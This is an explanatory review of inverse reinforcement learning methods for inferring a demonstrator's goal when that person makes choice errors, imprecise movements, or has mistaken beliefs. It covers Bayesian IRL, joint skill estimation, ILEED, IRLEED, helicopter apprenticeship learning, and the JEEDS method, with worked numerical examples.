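# Inferring what a demonstrator was trying to do when their skill is limited or their beliefs about the environment are wrong

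## How goals are inferred from behaviour, and where human errors enter

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what someone, called the demonstrator, is trying to achieve from a record of what they did. The learner tries to recover a reward function, which describes the demonstrator's goal by giving a numerical value to each outcome. Reward functions are hard to write by hand. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car merging onto a busy motorway. A designer can easily reward the car for matching the speed of the traffic, but then has to retune the numbers to keep it a safe distance from the cars in front and behind. Recordings of people driving are easier to get. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, believe the largest published use of IRL is a model of travellers'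 route preferences fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. The model improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

Most work in the field assumes that the demonstrator acted well, or nearly so. But people often choose badly, slip with their hands, are restricted by their equipment, or misunderstand what a control does. A smaller body of work models these errors together with the goal to try to recover what the demonstrator intended.

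### Failed actions and intended ones

Small children seem able to infer what someone was trying to do from failed attempts. In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) tested forty 18-month-olds with five toys, specially built so that no child could have seen them before. They included a dumbbell that came apart with a firm pull, a nylon loop to hang on a prong, and a box with a recessed button and a stick to push it with. Ten children watched an adult complete each action three times. Ten others saw only failures: the adult's hand slipped off the end of the dumbbell, the stick missed the button in a different direction each time, and the loop fell to the table beside the prong. The adult gave no sign of failure in words or expression. One control group saw no demonstration, and the other saw the adult handle the toys for the same length of time without any apparent aim.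 Each child then had 20 seconds with each toy.

The children who had seen only failures completed the intended action in 40 of 50 trials, compared with 38 of 50 for those who had seen it done properly and 12 and 10 for the control groups. The failure group took about five seconds on average, not significantly longer than the children who had seen the finished action, so they were not finding it by trial and error. In a second experiment, which used only the dumbbell, 60 percent of children pulled it apart after watching a person's hands slip off the ends, compared with 10 percent after watching a mechanical device with pincers make similar movements. Meltzoff concluded that children of this age already understand people, but not machines, in terms of goals.

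*Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"* (Huang, Heyes and Charman, 2002) challenges that conclusion. It repeated the first experiment with forty 19-month-olds in London and added a group that never saw the adult touch the toys. These children saw each toy in its starting state, then a cardboard screen, then the result. They produced the target action in 48 percent of trials, compared with 54 percent after failed attempts, 76 percent after a full demonstration and 25 percent after aimless handling. With ten children to a group, the 48, 54 and 76 percent figures did not differ significantly from one another. When Huang and colleagues counted only the first thing each child did, the children who had seen failures did no better than the controls. The children may have worked out what the toys were for from the toys themselves.

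The dispute is about which cues the children used, but a machine that has to infer a goal can use both. Knowing what a loop and a prong can do together narrows down the possible goals, and the direction of the failed movement helps to choose among them. Neither cue requires the observer to see the goal achieved. The children also rarely copied the failure. In the London study, copying it accounted for only 6 percent of first actions among children who had watched it.

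### Copying the actions or inferring the goal

A machine can learn from a demonstrator without inferring goals. In imitation learning, it treats the recording as examples, each pairing a state with the action the demonstrator took there, and fits a policy to them. A policy is a rule, possibly random, for picking an action in each state. This works well when the demonstrator is skilled. But a learner that faithfully copies Meltzoff's adult will drop the loop beside the prong every time, and more recordings will only make it copy that failure more accurately.

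A copied policy can also become useless after even a slight change in the environment, whereas the reward function still applies. Arora and Doshi make this point, following an argument by Stuart Russell. If somebody moves the prong to the other side of the table, a learner that knows the goal can plan a new movement.

But inferring a goal does not by itself remove the demonstrator's errors. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defined the task as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". An observer who takes "optimal" literally has to conclude that the adult wanted the loop on the table. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) has a similar limitation. It proved that its learner performs close to the expert's level on the expert's own unknown reward function, even if it never recovers that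 function, since many reward functions fit the same behaviour even when the demonstrator is perfect. That guarantee is useful when the demonstrator is an expert, but a learner watching a novice should aim to do better than the novice did.

So the observer needs an account of how goals turn into behaviour, mistakes included, which can then be run backwards.

### The standard model of a fallible demonstrator

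Nearly all of this work describes the demonstrator's situation as a Markov decision process. At each moment the world is in some state *s*, such as the positions of a hand and a loop, and the demonstrator takes an action *a*, such as moving the hand or letting go. The dynamics, T(s′ | s, a), give the probability of each next state s′. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. The reward function R gives the value of what happens, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

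From these ingredients one can compute Q(s, a), the total discounted reward expected after taking action *a* in state *s* and acting sensibly afterwards. A perfect demonstrator always takes the action with the highest Q. This model fits real data poorly because it usually allows only one action in each state. It gives any other action probability zero, so after a single mistake the observer must rule out every goal under which that action was a mistake.

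The usual remedy lets the demonstrator take worse actions sometimes, and costly mistakes less often than cheap ones:

P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′)), where the sum runs over all the available actions a′.

The rationality parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they get closer to always picking the better action.

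Suppose a guest in an unfamiliar house wants either hot or cold water from a tap with a single lever. Left gives hot and right gives cold. The water they want is worth 1 to them and the other kind is worth 0, so the Q-values are 1 and 0. With β = 1, a guest who wants hot water turns the lever left with probability e/(e + 1), or 73 percent. With β = 3, that rises to 95 percent.

The observer can use the same model to infer the goal from the action. The observer starts with even odds between the two goals and sees the guest turn the lever to the right. By Bayes' rule, the observer multiplies the prior probability of each goal by the probability of the observed action under that goal, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The probability that the guest wants cold water is then 73 percent if β = 1 and 95 percent if β = 3. The observer repeats this update for each further observation.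 If over four mornings the guest turns the lever left three times and right once, the odds in favour of hot water are about 7 to 1 at β = 1 and about 400 to 1 at β = 3. If the observer assumed perfect rationality, both goals would be ruled out, since neither explains all four mornings.

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out this scheme for Markov decision processes in general. They described the parameter, their α, as the degree of confidence in the demonstrator's ability to choose well. They also assumed that the demonstrator is trying to collect reward rather than experimenting, and that the demonstrator's policy stays the same over time. A guest who wiggles the lever to find out which way is hot violates both assumptions, because they are experimenting and will act differently once they know.

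They tested the method on simulated demonstrators in randomly generated problems of 10 to 1,000 states. One demonstrator had stopped learning reasonably close to the best policy, and another looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The method recovered rewards closer to the true ones than Ng and Russell's algorithm did, and its policies lost less value. The test is weak evidence about people whose mistakes are large or systematic, because the experimenters chose the demonstrators' errors and the first demonstrator was close to optimal.

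### Planning ahead when one expects to err

The tap involves a single decision. Over a longer task, Q depends on what the demonstrator will do later, and one has to decide whether their future mistakes count. Ramachandran and Amir used the Q-values of perfect play. Their demonstrator may slip now but plans as if they never will again. The more common choice today is the soft Bellman equation, which builds the same randomness into every later step:

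Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)], summed over next states s′

V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ(s, a)), summed over actions a

The first line defines the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. V(s) is a smoothed maximum of the Q values in that state, and as β grows it approaches the true maximum used in the ordinary Bellman equation. The two equations can be solved by guessing V, computing Q from it, computing a new V from Q, and repeating until the values converge.

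The smoothing also adds a bonus for the randomness of the choice itself, equal to the choice's entropy divided by β. At β = 1, the guest who wants hot water can expect a reward of 0.731 at the tap, but the soft value of standing there is log(e + 1), or 1.313. The bonus accounts for the other 0.582. A room with ten possible actions, none of which earns any reward, has a soft value of about 2.3 on the same scale. If γ is close to 1, the modelled demonstrator will choose that room over a guaranteed reward of 2 more often than not.

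Rawat and Rust remark that it is unclear why anyone should care about the entropy of their own policy. Economists derive the same equations in a way that makes better sense of the entropy bonus. They assume the person never errs. On each occasion, every action carries a small extra payoff that the person can see and the observer cannot, and the person picks the action with the highest total payoff. If these hidden payoffs follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the choice probabilities are exactly those above, with β equal to one over the spread of the payoffs. Having ten options is then worth something, because at least one will usually look attractive.

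The formula can be read in two ways. When the guest who generally likes hot water turns the lever to the right, they may have made a mistake, or they may have wanted cold water that morning. The formula gives the same probability in both cases. β therefore measures how much of a person's behaviour the reward function leaves unexplained, and calling the remainder "error" is a further assumption. The distinction matters when building machines that help people, because they should correct a person's mistakes but not their passing changes in preference.

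Economists developed the model first, with Daniel McFadden working out the one-shot version in the 1970s and Rust extending it to sequences of decisions in 1987, under the name dynamic discrete choice. Control engineering had a precursor in Rudolf Kalman's 1964 paper on when a control system is optimal for some objective. In machine learning, Ng and Russell gave the first algorithms in 2000. These chose, from the reward functions that fitted the observed policy, one that made it outperform the alternatives by as much as possible. Ramachandran and Amir later showed that this is a special case of their Bayesian method, with an optimal demonstrator and a prior that favours rewards near zero. Brian Ziebart and colleagues derived the exponential form differently in 2008 and 2010, by looking for the most random behaviour that still matched the demonstrator's on average in features such as road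 type. They correctly predicted nearly 80 percent of held-out routes driven by Pittsburgh taxi drivers. Their maximum-entropy method is almost the same model as Rust's. Cognitive scientists, meanwhile, were using similar calculations, under the name inverse planning, to explain how people read one another's intentions.

Most of these traditions use a single parameter to represent human fallibility. Rawat and Rust acknowledge that there is still relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people who are not fully rational, or on telling whether someone falls short because they cannot optimise or because they believe something false.

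### Three places where behaviour goes wrong

It helps to lay out the steps between wanting something and getting it:

goal → beliefs about the dynamics → choice of action → execution → outcome

The guest wants hot water and has some idea of what the lever does. They use that idea to choose an action, but their hand may perform a different one. An observer sees at most the action performed and its effect on the water.

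Suppose cold water comes out. The guest may have known that hot was on the left but, half awake, chosen right, which is the kind of unreliable choice that β describes. Or they may have chosen left but knocked the lever right with a soapy hand. This is an error of execution, and the execution noise σ measures how widely a person's movements scatter around the target. The lever may also have jammed so that it only moves right, in which case the guest's choice set, meaning the behaviours they could have produced with their body and controls, leaves out the one they wanted. Or the tap at home may have hot on the right, in which case the guest chose sensibly and moved precisely, but got cold water because of a mistaken belief about the dynamics.

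In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) focus on people who are mistaken about the effects of their actions, such as a tennis player who hits the ball into the net or a driver who skids on an icy road. They call a person's beliefs about these effects an internal dynamics model. Actions that look poor in the real world may be close to optimal under that model.

In the mathematics, each error has its own place. Write T̂ for the internal dynamics model and *m* for the target action. The probability of seeing action *a* is then

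P(a | s) = Σ P(a | m, σ) · P(m | s, β, R, T̂), summed over target actions m.

The second factor is the earlier exponential rule, with Q-values computed from T̂, the dynamics the demonstrator believes in. The real dynamics T affect only what happens after the demonstrator acts. A choice set limits which actions are available. The planner is the whole process that turns a reward function into behaviour, including any errors. The standard model is the planner in which T̂ equals T, movements are exact and every action is available.

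The choice of planner changes what an observer should conclude from the same turn of the lever. The figures below assume even odds before a single turn to the right.

| How the observer models the guest | Probability that the guest wants cold water |
|---|---|
| Knows the tap, β = 3, moves exactly | 95% |
| Knows the tap, β = 1, moves exactly | 73% |
| Knows the tap, β = 3, lever goes the wrong way one time in ten | 86% |
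| Can only push the lever to the right | 50% |
| β = 3, moves exactly, thinks hot is on the right | 5% |

Less reliable choices and occasional slips weaken the evidence about what the demonstrator wants, and a jammed lever removes it. In those cases, an observer with the wrong model is too confident in the answer or not confident enough. If the demonstrator has a mistaken belief that the observer doesn't account for, the observer infers the opposite preference, and more data strengthens the error. For example, an observer who assumes that the guest understands the tap, and who sees the guest run cold water on four mornings, gives odds of about 160,000 to 1 at β = 3 that the guest prefers cold water.

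A real guest would have worked out the tap by the second morning, but other false beliefs last longer. Reddy and colleagues cite a classic finding that, even after a lifetime of seeing objects move, people judge motion in a way that resembles Aristotelian impetus theory more than Newton's mechanics, and tend to ignore or underestimate inertia.

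## Treating skill as the amount of random error

The simplest model of skill gives each demonstrator a single β and estimates it together with the reward. The observer doesn't have to know beforehand how reliable the demonstrator is, because inconsistent behaviour is evidence of a low β.

Take the guest who turned the lever left on three mornings and right on one. Suppose the observer considers two goals, hot and cold water, and two levels of skill, β = 1 and β = 3, and starts with all four combinations equally likely. Updating on the four turns gives:

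| | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Wants hot water | 65.5% | 25.6% |
| Wants cold water | 8.9% | 0.1% |

The odds in favour of hot water are about 10 to 1, between the earlier odds for a fixed β of 1 and a fixed β of 3. The observer also now thinks the guest is about three times as likely to have a β of 1 as a β of 3.

### Estimating β and the reward together

Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020), in *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, extend this calculation to sequences of decisions. For them, expertise is the ability to choose actions that serve one's own goal, so someone with unusual preferences who pursues them reliably counts as an expert. The robot computes

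P(R, β | data) ∝ P(R, β) · Π P(a | s, R, β), multiplied over all observed states and actions.

The last factor is the exponential rule, with Q-values from the soft Bellman equation. The reward is a weighted sum of features that the robot already knows about, such as the length of the path or whether the current position is on a road. Inferring the reward therefore means inferring the weights. (The β in the paper is a temperature, so a high value there means low skill. The values below are its inverse.)

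The experiments tested two ways of doing the calculation. In the first, the robot has a list of candidate pairs, each a set of weights and a value of β. It solves the soft Bellman equation once for each pair, then updates the pair's probability after every demonstration. Five features with five possible weights each already give 3,124 sets of weights, so the experiments used random samples of 5 to 20 sets, combined with six values of β from 0.1 to 100.

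The second method replaces the list with a random search, adapted from Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian IRL to cover β as well. From its current guess, the robot picks a neighbouring pair of weights and β on a fine grid and solves the soft Bellman equation for that pair. It moves to the new pair if that pair is more probable given the data. If the new pair is less probable, the robot still moves there some of the time, which keeps the search from getting stuck. The search took about four times as long as the list method.

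In simulations, a person steered a robot across random maps with roads, slow zones, crowded areas and places to avoid. The list method could usually identify the driver's skill as low, medium or high after about five trips, but it needed about fifteen to estimate the weights. For the worst drivers, twenty trips were too few to distinguish a β of 0.1 from one of 0.2, because drivers with either value steered almost at random.

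Fixing β at a value from the wrong skill group put the values computed from the inferred reward about a hundred times further from the true ones than joint estimation did. The fixed values of β were deliberately far off, so the factor of a hundred reflects a gross misjudgement, such as taking a novice for an expert. Fixing the wrong goal made the estimates of skill worse. The joint method also had an advantage in these tests, because the true pair was on its list. When the true pair was missing, the error in the values grew about sixfold. The random search did better in such cases, and after 40 trips the list's error was about 2.5 times as large as the random search's.

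Carreno-Medrano and colleagues then applied the list method to six real people. Each person marked roads and restricted areas on the plan of a simulated warehouse, then steered a robot through it once. The method estimated a β between 3.3 and 3.6 for three of them and about 1 for the other three. One of the less skilled drivers took 176 steps, changed direction 39 times and broke the road rules 40 times. The best route for the goal inferred from this drive took 110 steps, with three changes of direction and no violations.

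That is the kind of correction the method is meant to make, but nobody knows these people's true weights, and some of the estimates look odd. The method estimated that two people put zero weight on staying out of restricted areas they had drawn themselves, although one of them never entered such an area. For a third person, a single drive wasn't enough to determine whether they were a skilled driver who didn't care about the roads or an unskilled one who didn't care about the restricted areas.

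### More skill or stronger preferences

Even unlimited data leaves one ambiguity in this model, because behaviour depends only on the product of β and the difference in value between the actions. A person with β = 2 chooses the better of two actions with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88, if it is worth 1 more than the other. The probability is the same if β = 1 and the better action is worth 2 more.

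The same holds over long tasks. Doubling every reward and halving β doubles the Q-values and state values given by the soft Bellman equation. This leaves βQ unchanged, and with it the probability of every action in every state, so the observer can't tell a careful person with mild preferences from a careless one with strong preferences.

The usual remedy is to fix the scale by convention. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues do this in their list method by rescaling the weights to add up to 1. Their random search only sets an upper limit on the weights, so the prior has to determine the scale.

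With a single demonstrator, the convention is often harmless. Doubling every reward doesn't change how the routes rank, so a robot that only needs to find the best route can use either set of rewards. But the value of β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards, so one can't compare β across tasks unless their rewards are on the same scale.

The ambiguity is more harmful when a robot pools demonstrations from people of different skill. Suppose one guest, with β = 3, shows a household robot which water people want, and another, with β = 1, shows it whether they want the lamp on. Both choices matter equally, with the better option worth 1 more than the alternative in each. The first guest chooses correctly 95 percent of the time and the second 73 percent. A robot that assumes β = 1 for both will infer that the water matters three times as much as the lamp. If it has time for only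 one of them, it will choose the water because the guest who demonstrated that choice made fewer errors.

Giving each guest a separate β doesn't solve this if their rewards are separate too, because the second guest may be careless or may not care much about the lamp. But if both guests want the same things and face the same choice, the value gap is the same for both, so the robot can compare their skill. The first guest's log-odds of choosing correctly are three times the second's, so the first guest's β must be three times as high. This determines the ratio of their βs, though the overall scale is still arbitrary.

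### Learning from a crowd

Large collections of demonstrations usually come from many people, and the learner often knows who contributed what but not how good they were. Ordinary imitation learning treats them all alike. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, propose a method called ILEED, which estimates each person's skill from the demonstrations alone. It assumes that everyone is aiming at the same good policy π\* and replaces some of their actions with random ones:

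P(a | s, person i) = ρᵢ(s) π\*(a | s) + (1 − ρᵢ(s)) / n

Here n is the number of available actions, and ρᵢ(s) is person i's skill in state s, between 0 and 1. Someone with ρ = 1 follows the good policy exactly, and someone with ρ = 0 acts at random. Unlike a model that uses β, this one makes a disastrous mistake as likely as a trivial one. For continuous movements, ILEED instead represents lower skill as a wider spread around the intended movement, much as execution noise would.

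A person's skill can vary from state to state because people are good at different things. ILEED represents each state by a list of numbers for the abilities it requires, and each person by a matching list for the abilities they have. It multiplies the lists entry by entry, adds up the results and squashes the total to between 0 and 1.

Training adjusts the policy and both kinds of list to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. In effect, it weights each action by the probability that it came from the good policy rather than the random part. Suppose there are four actions and the current estimate of π\* gives one of them probability 0.5. That action gets a weight of 0.95 if a person with ρ = 0.9 takes it, but 0.33 if a person with ρ = 0.2 does. Better estimates of skill improve the policy, which in turn improves the estimates of skill.

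The scale ambiguity also appears here, in another form. If everyone takes the better of two actions 70 percent of the time, the good policy may be to do exactly that, or it may be to always take the better action, with everyone's skill at ρ = 0.4. Beliaev and colleagues prove that the learner can recover the policy under certain conditions. It must already know which abilities each state requires, and the states must share enough of those abilities that lowering its estimate of everyone's skill in one state would worsen the fit in others.

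In one simulated test, an agent had to avoid moving obstacles, and nine of the ten demonstrators acted almost entirely at random. ILEED scored 0.91 out of a possible 1, and ordinary imitation scored 0.18. When all ten demonstrators were competent, ILEED scored 0.94 and ordinary imitation scored 0.63. Filtering out bad demonstrators can't explain ILEED's advantage in the second case, so it probably doesn't explain all of its advantage in the first case either.

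The gains on human data were smaller. Six people of varying ability steered a robot arm to place a square nut on a rod. Averaged over different mixtures of their data, ILEED succeeded 66.4 percent of the time and the strongest imitation method 61.6 percent. With the data from all six, both reached 78 percent. In chess, ILEED learned from endgames by players in five rating bands, without seeing the ratings. Its skill estimates put the bands in the right order, though they only ranged from 0.921 to 0.933.

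Skill did not need to vary by state in any of these tests. Letting it vary helped only when an agent had to perform three different tasks in a row and each demonstrator was an expert at one and nearly random at the other two. The best demonstrator scored 0.44 on average, while ILEED scored 0.70 by combining the demonstrators' strengths. When all three demonstrators were experts at every task, ILEED did slightly worse than they did.

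### From a shared policy to a shared reward

ILEED learns a policy, so like other imitation methods, it has trouble when the environment changes. Its successor, IRLEED, learns a reward. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025) model each person as having two kinds of error. Person i has their own βᵢ and pursues a slightly wrong reward, R + bᵢ, where R is the true reward that everyone shares and bᵢ is that person's bias. Their actions follow the exponential rule, with Q-values computed from the biased reward.

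As before, training makes the recorded behaviour as probable as possible. When rewards are weighted sums of features, the updates are easy to interpret. Write θ for the weights of the shared reward, let bᵢ stand for the bias in those weights, and let Dᵢ be the difference between the features in person i's behaviour and the features that the current model predicts for them. Each training step then moves

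- θ in the direction Σ βᵢDᵢ, summed over people
- bᵢ in the direction βᵢDᵢ
- βᵢ in the direction (θ + bᵢ) · Dᵢ

Everyone contributes to the shared reward, but people with a higher β contribute more. The third update compares the reward each person collected with the reward the model predicted, and lowers βᵢ if the prediction was higher.

Ordinary maximum-entropy IRL assumes that everyone has the same β and no bias. Beliaev and Pedarsani show that the policy it fits to a mixed group performs only as well as the group's average member. IRLEED can do better, but its shared reward is ambiguous. Only the product βᵢ(θ + bᵢ) affects person i's behaviour, so personal biases could account for all of the behaviour even if the shared reward were zero. To prevent this, the practical version penalises large biases, which tends to put whatever people have in common into the shared reward.

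In a simple grid world, IRLEED's policies improved on those of maximum-entropy IRL by an average of 30 percent across 121 mixtures of simulated demonstrators. In a simulated moon landing with imprecise and biased demonstrators, it achieved 1.28 times the best demonstrator's score, compared with 0.68 times for inverse soft-Q learning, a standard method. In the Atari game Qbert, IRLEED scored 8,049 when it learned only from a trained program's games and 9,336 when the experimenters added games by human players, which were nearly useless by themselves. On a harder simulated walking task, it handled bad demonstrations better than inverse soft-Q learning did, but it performed worse than either method did with the expert's data alone.

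Most of these results measure how well the learner performs, and only the grid-world experiment tested whether it recovered the right reward. There, the experimenters drew each person's bias at random from a distribution centred on zero, so the biases tended to cancel out across people, though real biases may not.

### Looking different distances ahead

People also fall short because they don't look far enough ahead, which a single β can only treat as noise. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) lets the planning distance vary from moment to moment. It builds on adversarial IRL, which trains a simulated agent to pursue an inferred reward and adjusts that reward according to how the agent's actions differ from people's.

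Their method trains several agents on one shared reward. In a task about crossing a road, the agents add up the reward over 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps and rely on a learned estimate for whatever comes later. The final model mixes them:

P(a | s) = Σ p(h | s) πₕ(a | s), summed over planning distances h

where πₕ is the policy of the agent that looks h steps ahead. Training first learns the reward and the agents, giving every distance equal weight, and then fits the weights p(h | s) to people's actions.

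They tested the model on 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking on a simulated motorway. On new episodes, its most probable action matched the person's 65 percent of the time on the road and 72 percent on the motorway. The figures were 55 and 63 percent for standard adversarial IRL, and 62 and 68 percent for a version whose planning distance could change only between episodes, so part of the gain comes from letting planning distance vary within an episode. Plain imitation predicted better than any of these, at 69 and 79 percent, but it doesn't infer a reward.

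The new planner changed the inferred goal much less than it changed the predictions. Its inferred rewards correlated with the standard method's at 0.75 on the road and 0.86 on the motorway, about as closely as repeated runs of either method correlated with each other. Kim and colleagues also found that the inferred reward favoured stepping forward over waiting in all ten traffic situations they compared, even though people waited more often in six of them. This is plausible, since someone who wants to cross may wait because a car is coming. Still, better predictions of people's actions are only indirect evidence that a method has found what they wanted.

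### Several flawed flights, one intended path

Another approach sets the reward aside at first and estimates the movement the person was trying to make. Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008), in *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, used it to teach a model helicopter aerobatics. Even an expert pilot can't fly a perfect flip, but the errors vary from flip to flip, so Coates, Abbeel and Ng treated each flight as a noisy copy of one hidden path, the one the pilot intended.

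Simply averaging the flights at each moment doesn't work. The pilot flies some parts faster in one attempt than in another, so the same second may find the helicopter upside down in one recording and halfway round in the next. The average may also be a path that no helicopter could fly. The model therefore has two parts:

z(t + 1) = f(z(t)) + noise

y(j) = z(τ(j)) + d(j) + noise

The hidden path z contains the helicopter's intended state and controls at each moment. The function f is a rough model of how helicopters move, and it keeps the path close to something flyable. The j-th moment of a recorded flight, y(j), corresponds to moment τ(j) of the hidden path, and each flight has its own timing τ. The noise in the last line covers measurement errors and the pilot's mistakes.

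The term d represents drift, which independent noise can't capture. During a flip, the helicopter slowly moves away from where it started, so if it is two metres too far east at one moment, it will be about two metres too far east at the next. The model gives each flight its own drift, which changes gradually over time.

To estimate the hidden path, the algorithm starts with a guess at the timing and alternates between two steps:

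1. With the timing fixed, it estimates the hidden path with a Kalman smoother, which combines all the flights with the rough model of the helicopter, using data from before and after each moment. It also updates its estimates of how large the various errors are.
2. With the path fixed, it finds the best timing for each flight by dynamic time warping, a method from speech recognition for matching recordings made at different speeds.

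If the remaining errors in five flights are independent, combining the flights reduces the typical error by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. The rough model's predictions of vertical acceleration were sometimes badly wrong in violent manoeuvres, so the algorithm also corrects the model wherever the flights consistently depart from it.

The experimenters still built some of their own knowledge into the algorithm, such as that a good flip stays in one place and that a loop should lie in a vertical plane. They also chose which demonstrations to use. The pilot usually flew each manoeuvre about ten times, and they kept the five or so good attempts, according to a fuller account of the project in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (Abbeel, Coates and Ng, 2010).

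A computer then flew the helicopter, with a reward for staying close to the inferred path. Its controllers performed as well as the expert pilot and often better. In the tic-toc, where the helicopter swings back and forth like an upside-down pendulum, a hand-designed path had failed repeatedly. The inferred path worked on the first attempt, and the helicopter clearly outperformed the pilot's demonstrations. In rolls on the spot, its position varied by about 2.3 metres, compared with 4.6 metres for the best earlier controller, which had followed a hand-designed path. In its first full airshow, the helicopter strayed from the intended path by an average of 3.3 metres (root mean square). This error fell to 1.75 metres after the team used the helicopter's own flights to improve the model of its motion.

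Inferring the pilot's intention was only part of this success. A computer can also hold a given path more steadily than a human pilot can, and the flights don't separate the two effects. But the failed tic-toc suggests that steady control wasn't enough without a good path to follow.

### Mistakes that people share

All these methods depend on errors differing from one attempt or person to the next. Suppose each demonstration misses the target by c + e, where c is the same every time and e is random with an average of zero. The average of many demonstrations still misses by about c, and their scatter reveals only the size of e. If the pilot had always drifted east by the same amount, the algorithm could have identified this as a mistake only from the instruction to stay in one place.

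Weighting people by skill can make the inference worse. Suppose ten guests all want hot water, but nine of them come from houses where hot is on the right. Those nine reliably turn the lever right and get cold water. A learner that assumes the guests know the tap will infer that they want cold water and give the nine a high β. The tenth guest, who does know the tap, gets a β of zero and has no influence on the answer. This happens because β measures how consistently people act on the inferred goal, whether or not their beliefs about the tap are correct.

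IRLEED's personal bias terms don't help either. All nine guests have the same apparent bias towards cold water, and the simplest way to fit it is to put it in the shared reward.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, offer a partial way out, which doesn't let the majority decide. Somebody first states how far each demonstrator may fall short of the best possible return. The learner then keeps every reward under which all of them stay within their allowances:

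best possible return under R − demonstrator k's return under R ≤ allowance k, for every k

Each new demonstrator can only narrow the set of possible reward functions. The method also requires each function's rewards to add up to a fixed total. Otherwise, the scale ambiguity would make the method fail, because shrinking all the rewards would bring any demonstrator within their allowance.

In one test, a traveller had to cross a large grid with 20 portals. Each of the 20 demonstrators knew how to use only one portal, so 19 of them ignored any given portal. A maximum-entropy method with the same β for everyone learned almost nothing from the additional demonstrators. Under the reward it inferred, the truly best behaviour fell short of the optimum by 0.56 with one demonstrator and 0.55 with all 20. With the new method, the shortfall dropped from 0.39 to 0.04. The new method can rule out a reward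 that makes a portal worthless if that reward puts the one person who used the portal outside their allowance, because a single violation is enough.

The result was similar for a small language model that learned to use arithmetic tools from five demonstrators, each of whom knew only one tool. The new method ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 70 percent of the time on average. The maximum-entropy method did so only 32 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing, because it had learned the common mistakes as part of the goal.

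The learner rejects the true reward if a demonstrator falls further short of optimal than their allowance permits, and it keeps too many wrong rewards if the allowances are too large. It never rejects a reward that is the same everywhere, since everyone is optimal under it, so it also needs a rule for choosing among the remaining rewards. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues choose the one under which the demonstrators most outperform a policy known to be bad.

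The method also needs at least one demonstrator to get each part of the task right. In the grid, every portal had one demonstrator who knew it. If all ten guests came from houses with hot on the right, no one would turn the lever left, and the data would contain no evidence that hot water was the goal.

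## Imprecise movement and limited controls

Combining many attempts at the same movement shows where a person was aiming. That was enough in the helicopter project, because the pilot was aiming for the intended path itself. But people who know they are imprecise often aim somewhere other than where they want to end up. Golfers, for example, aim to the right of the flag when there is a pond to its left. Their average shot therefore lands to the right of the hole, and collecting more shots won't bring the average closer to the hole.

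### Aiming away from the prize

Suppose a player slides a counter along a line. Landing between 0 and 1 wins 10 points, landing below 0 loses 10, and landing above 1 scores nothing. The player chooses a target action *t*, and the counter stops at *t* plus a Gaussian error with standard deviation σ, the execution noise. The player's expected score is

V(t, σ) = 10 Φ((1 − t)/σ) − 20 Φ(−t/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Moving the target to the right makes the counter less likely to fall into the penalty zone but more likely to overshoot the prize. Crossing the edge at 0 changes the score by 20 points, and crossing the edge at 1 changes it by only 10. The best target is therefore the point from which the counter is half as likely to stop right at 0 as right at 1, which works out as

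best target = 0.5 + σ² ln 2

| Execution noise σ | Best target | Average score there | Average score from aiming at the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 5.7 | 5.2 |
| 1 | 1.19 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 3.27 | 0.3 | −2.0 |

Once σ exceeds about 0.85, the best target lies outside the prize zone. A sensible player with σ = 1 overshoots the prize on 58 percent of turns and wins it on only 31 percent.

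A learner who assumes that the player wants to land where they aim will conclude that they want to land just above 1. If a robot with σ = 0.1 adopts that goal and aims at 1.19, it will score about 0.3 points a turn, although it could score almost 10 by aiming near the middle of the prize zone. The player's target suits the player's level of precision, so the robot needs to know the payoffs to work out the best target for its own.

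### Estimating precision when the target is hidden

An observer who knew the target could estimate σ directly from the misses, but usually only the player knows the target. Archibald and Nieves-Rivera (2024), in *Estimating Agent Skill in Continuous Action Domains*, propose a method for this situation called JEEDS (joint estimation of execution and decision-making skill). The observer knows the payoffs, sees where each dart lands, and estimates both σ and β, which here applies to the choice of target.

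For each combination of σ and β, the method computes V(t, σ) for every possible target, then the probability that a player with those skills would aim there, and finally the probability of the landing point *x*:

P(t | σ, β) = exp(βV(t, σ)) / Σ exp(βV(t′, σ)), where the sum runs over all targets t′

P(x | σ, β) = Σ P(t | σ, β) φ(x; t, σ), summed over targets t

Here φ(x; t, σ) is the Gaussian density at *x* when the player aims at *t*. A player with a larger σ should choose different targets and also misses them by more. The observer starts by treating every combination as equally likely and updates by Bayes' rule after every throw.

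Suppose the counter in the earlier game stops at 1.2. If the observer assumes that the player always picks the best target, σ = 0.1 is practically impossible, and σ = 1 fits well, with a density of 0.40. But a precise player who picks targets at random between −2 and 3 would also land there with a density of 0.20. One throw can hardly show whether the player threw imprecisely or chose a poor target. An observer who assumes how good the player is at either choosing targets or hitting them can easily misjudge the other skill.

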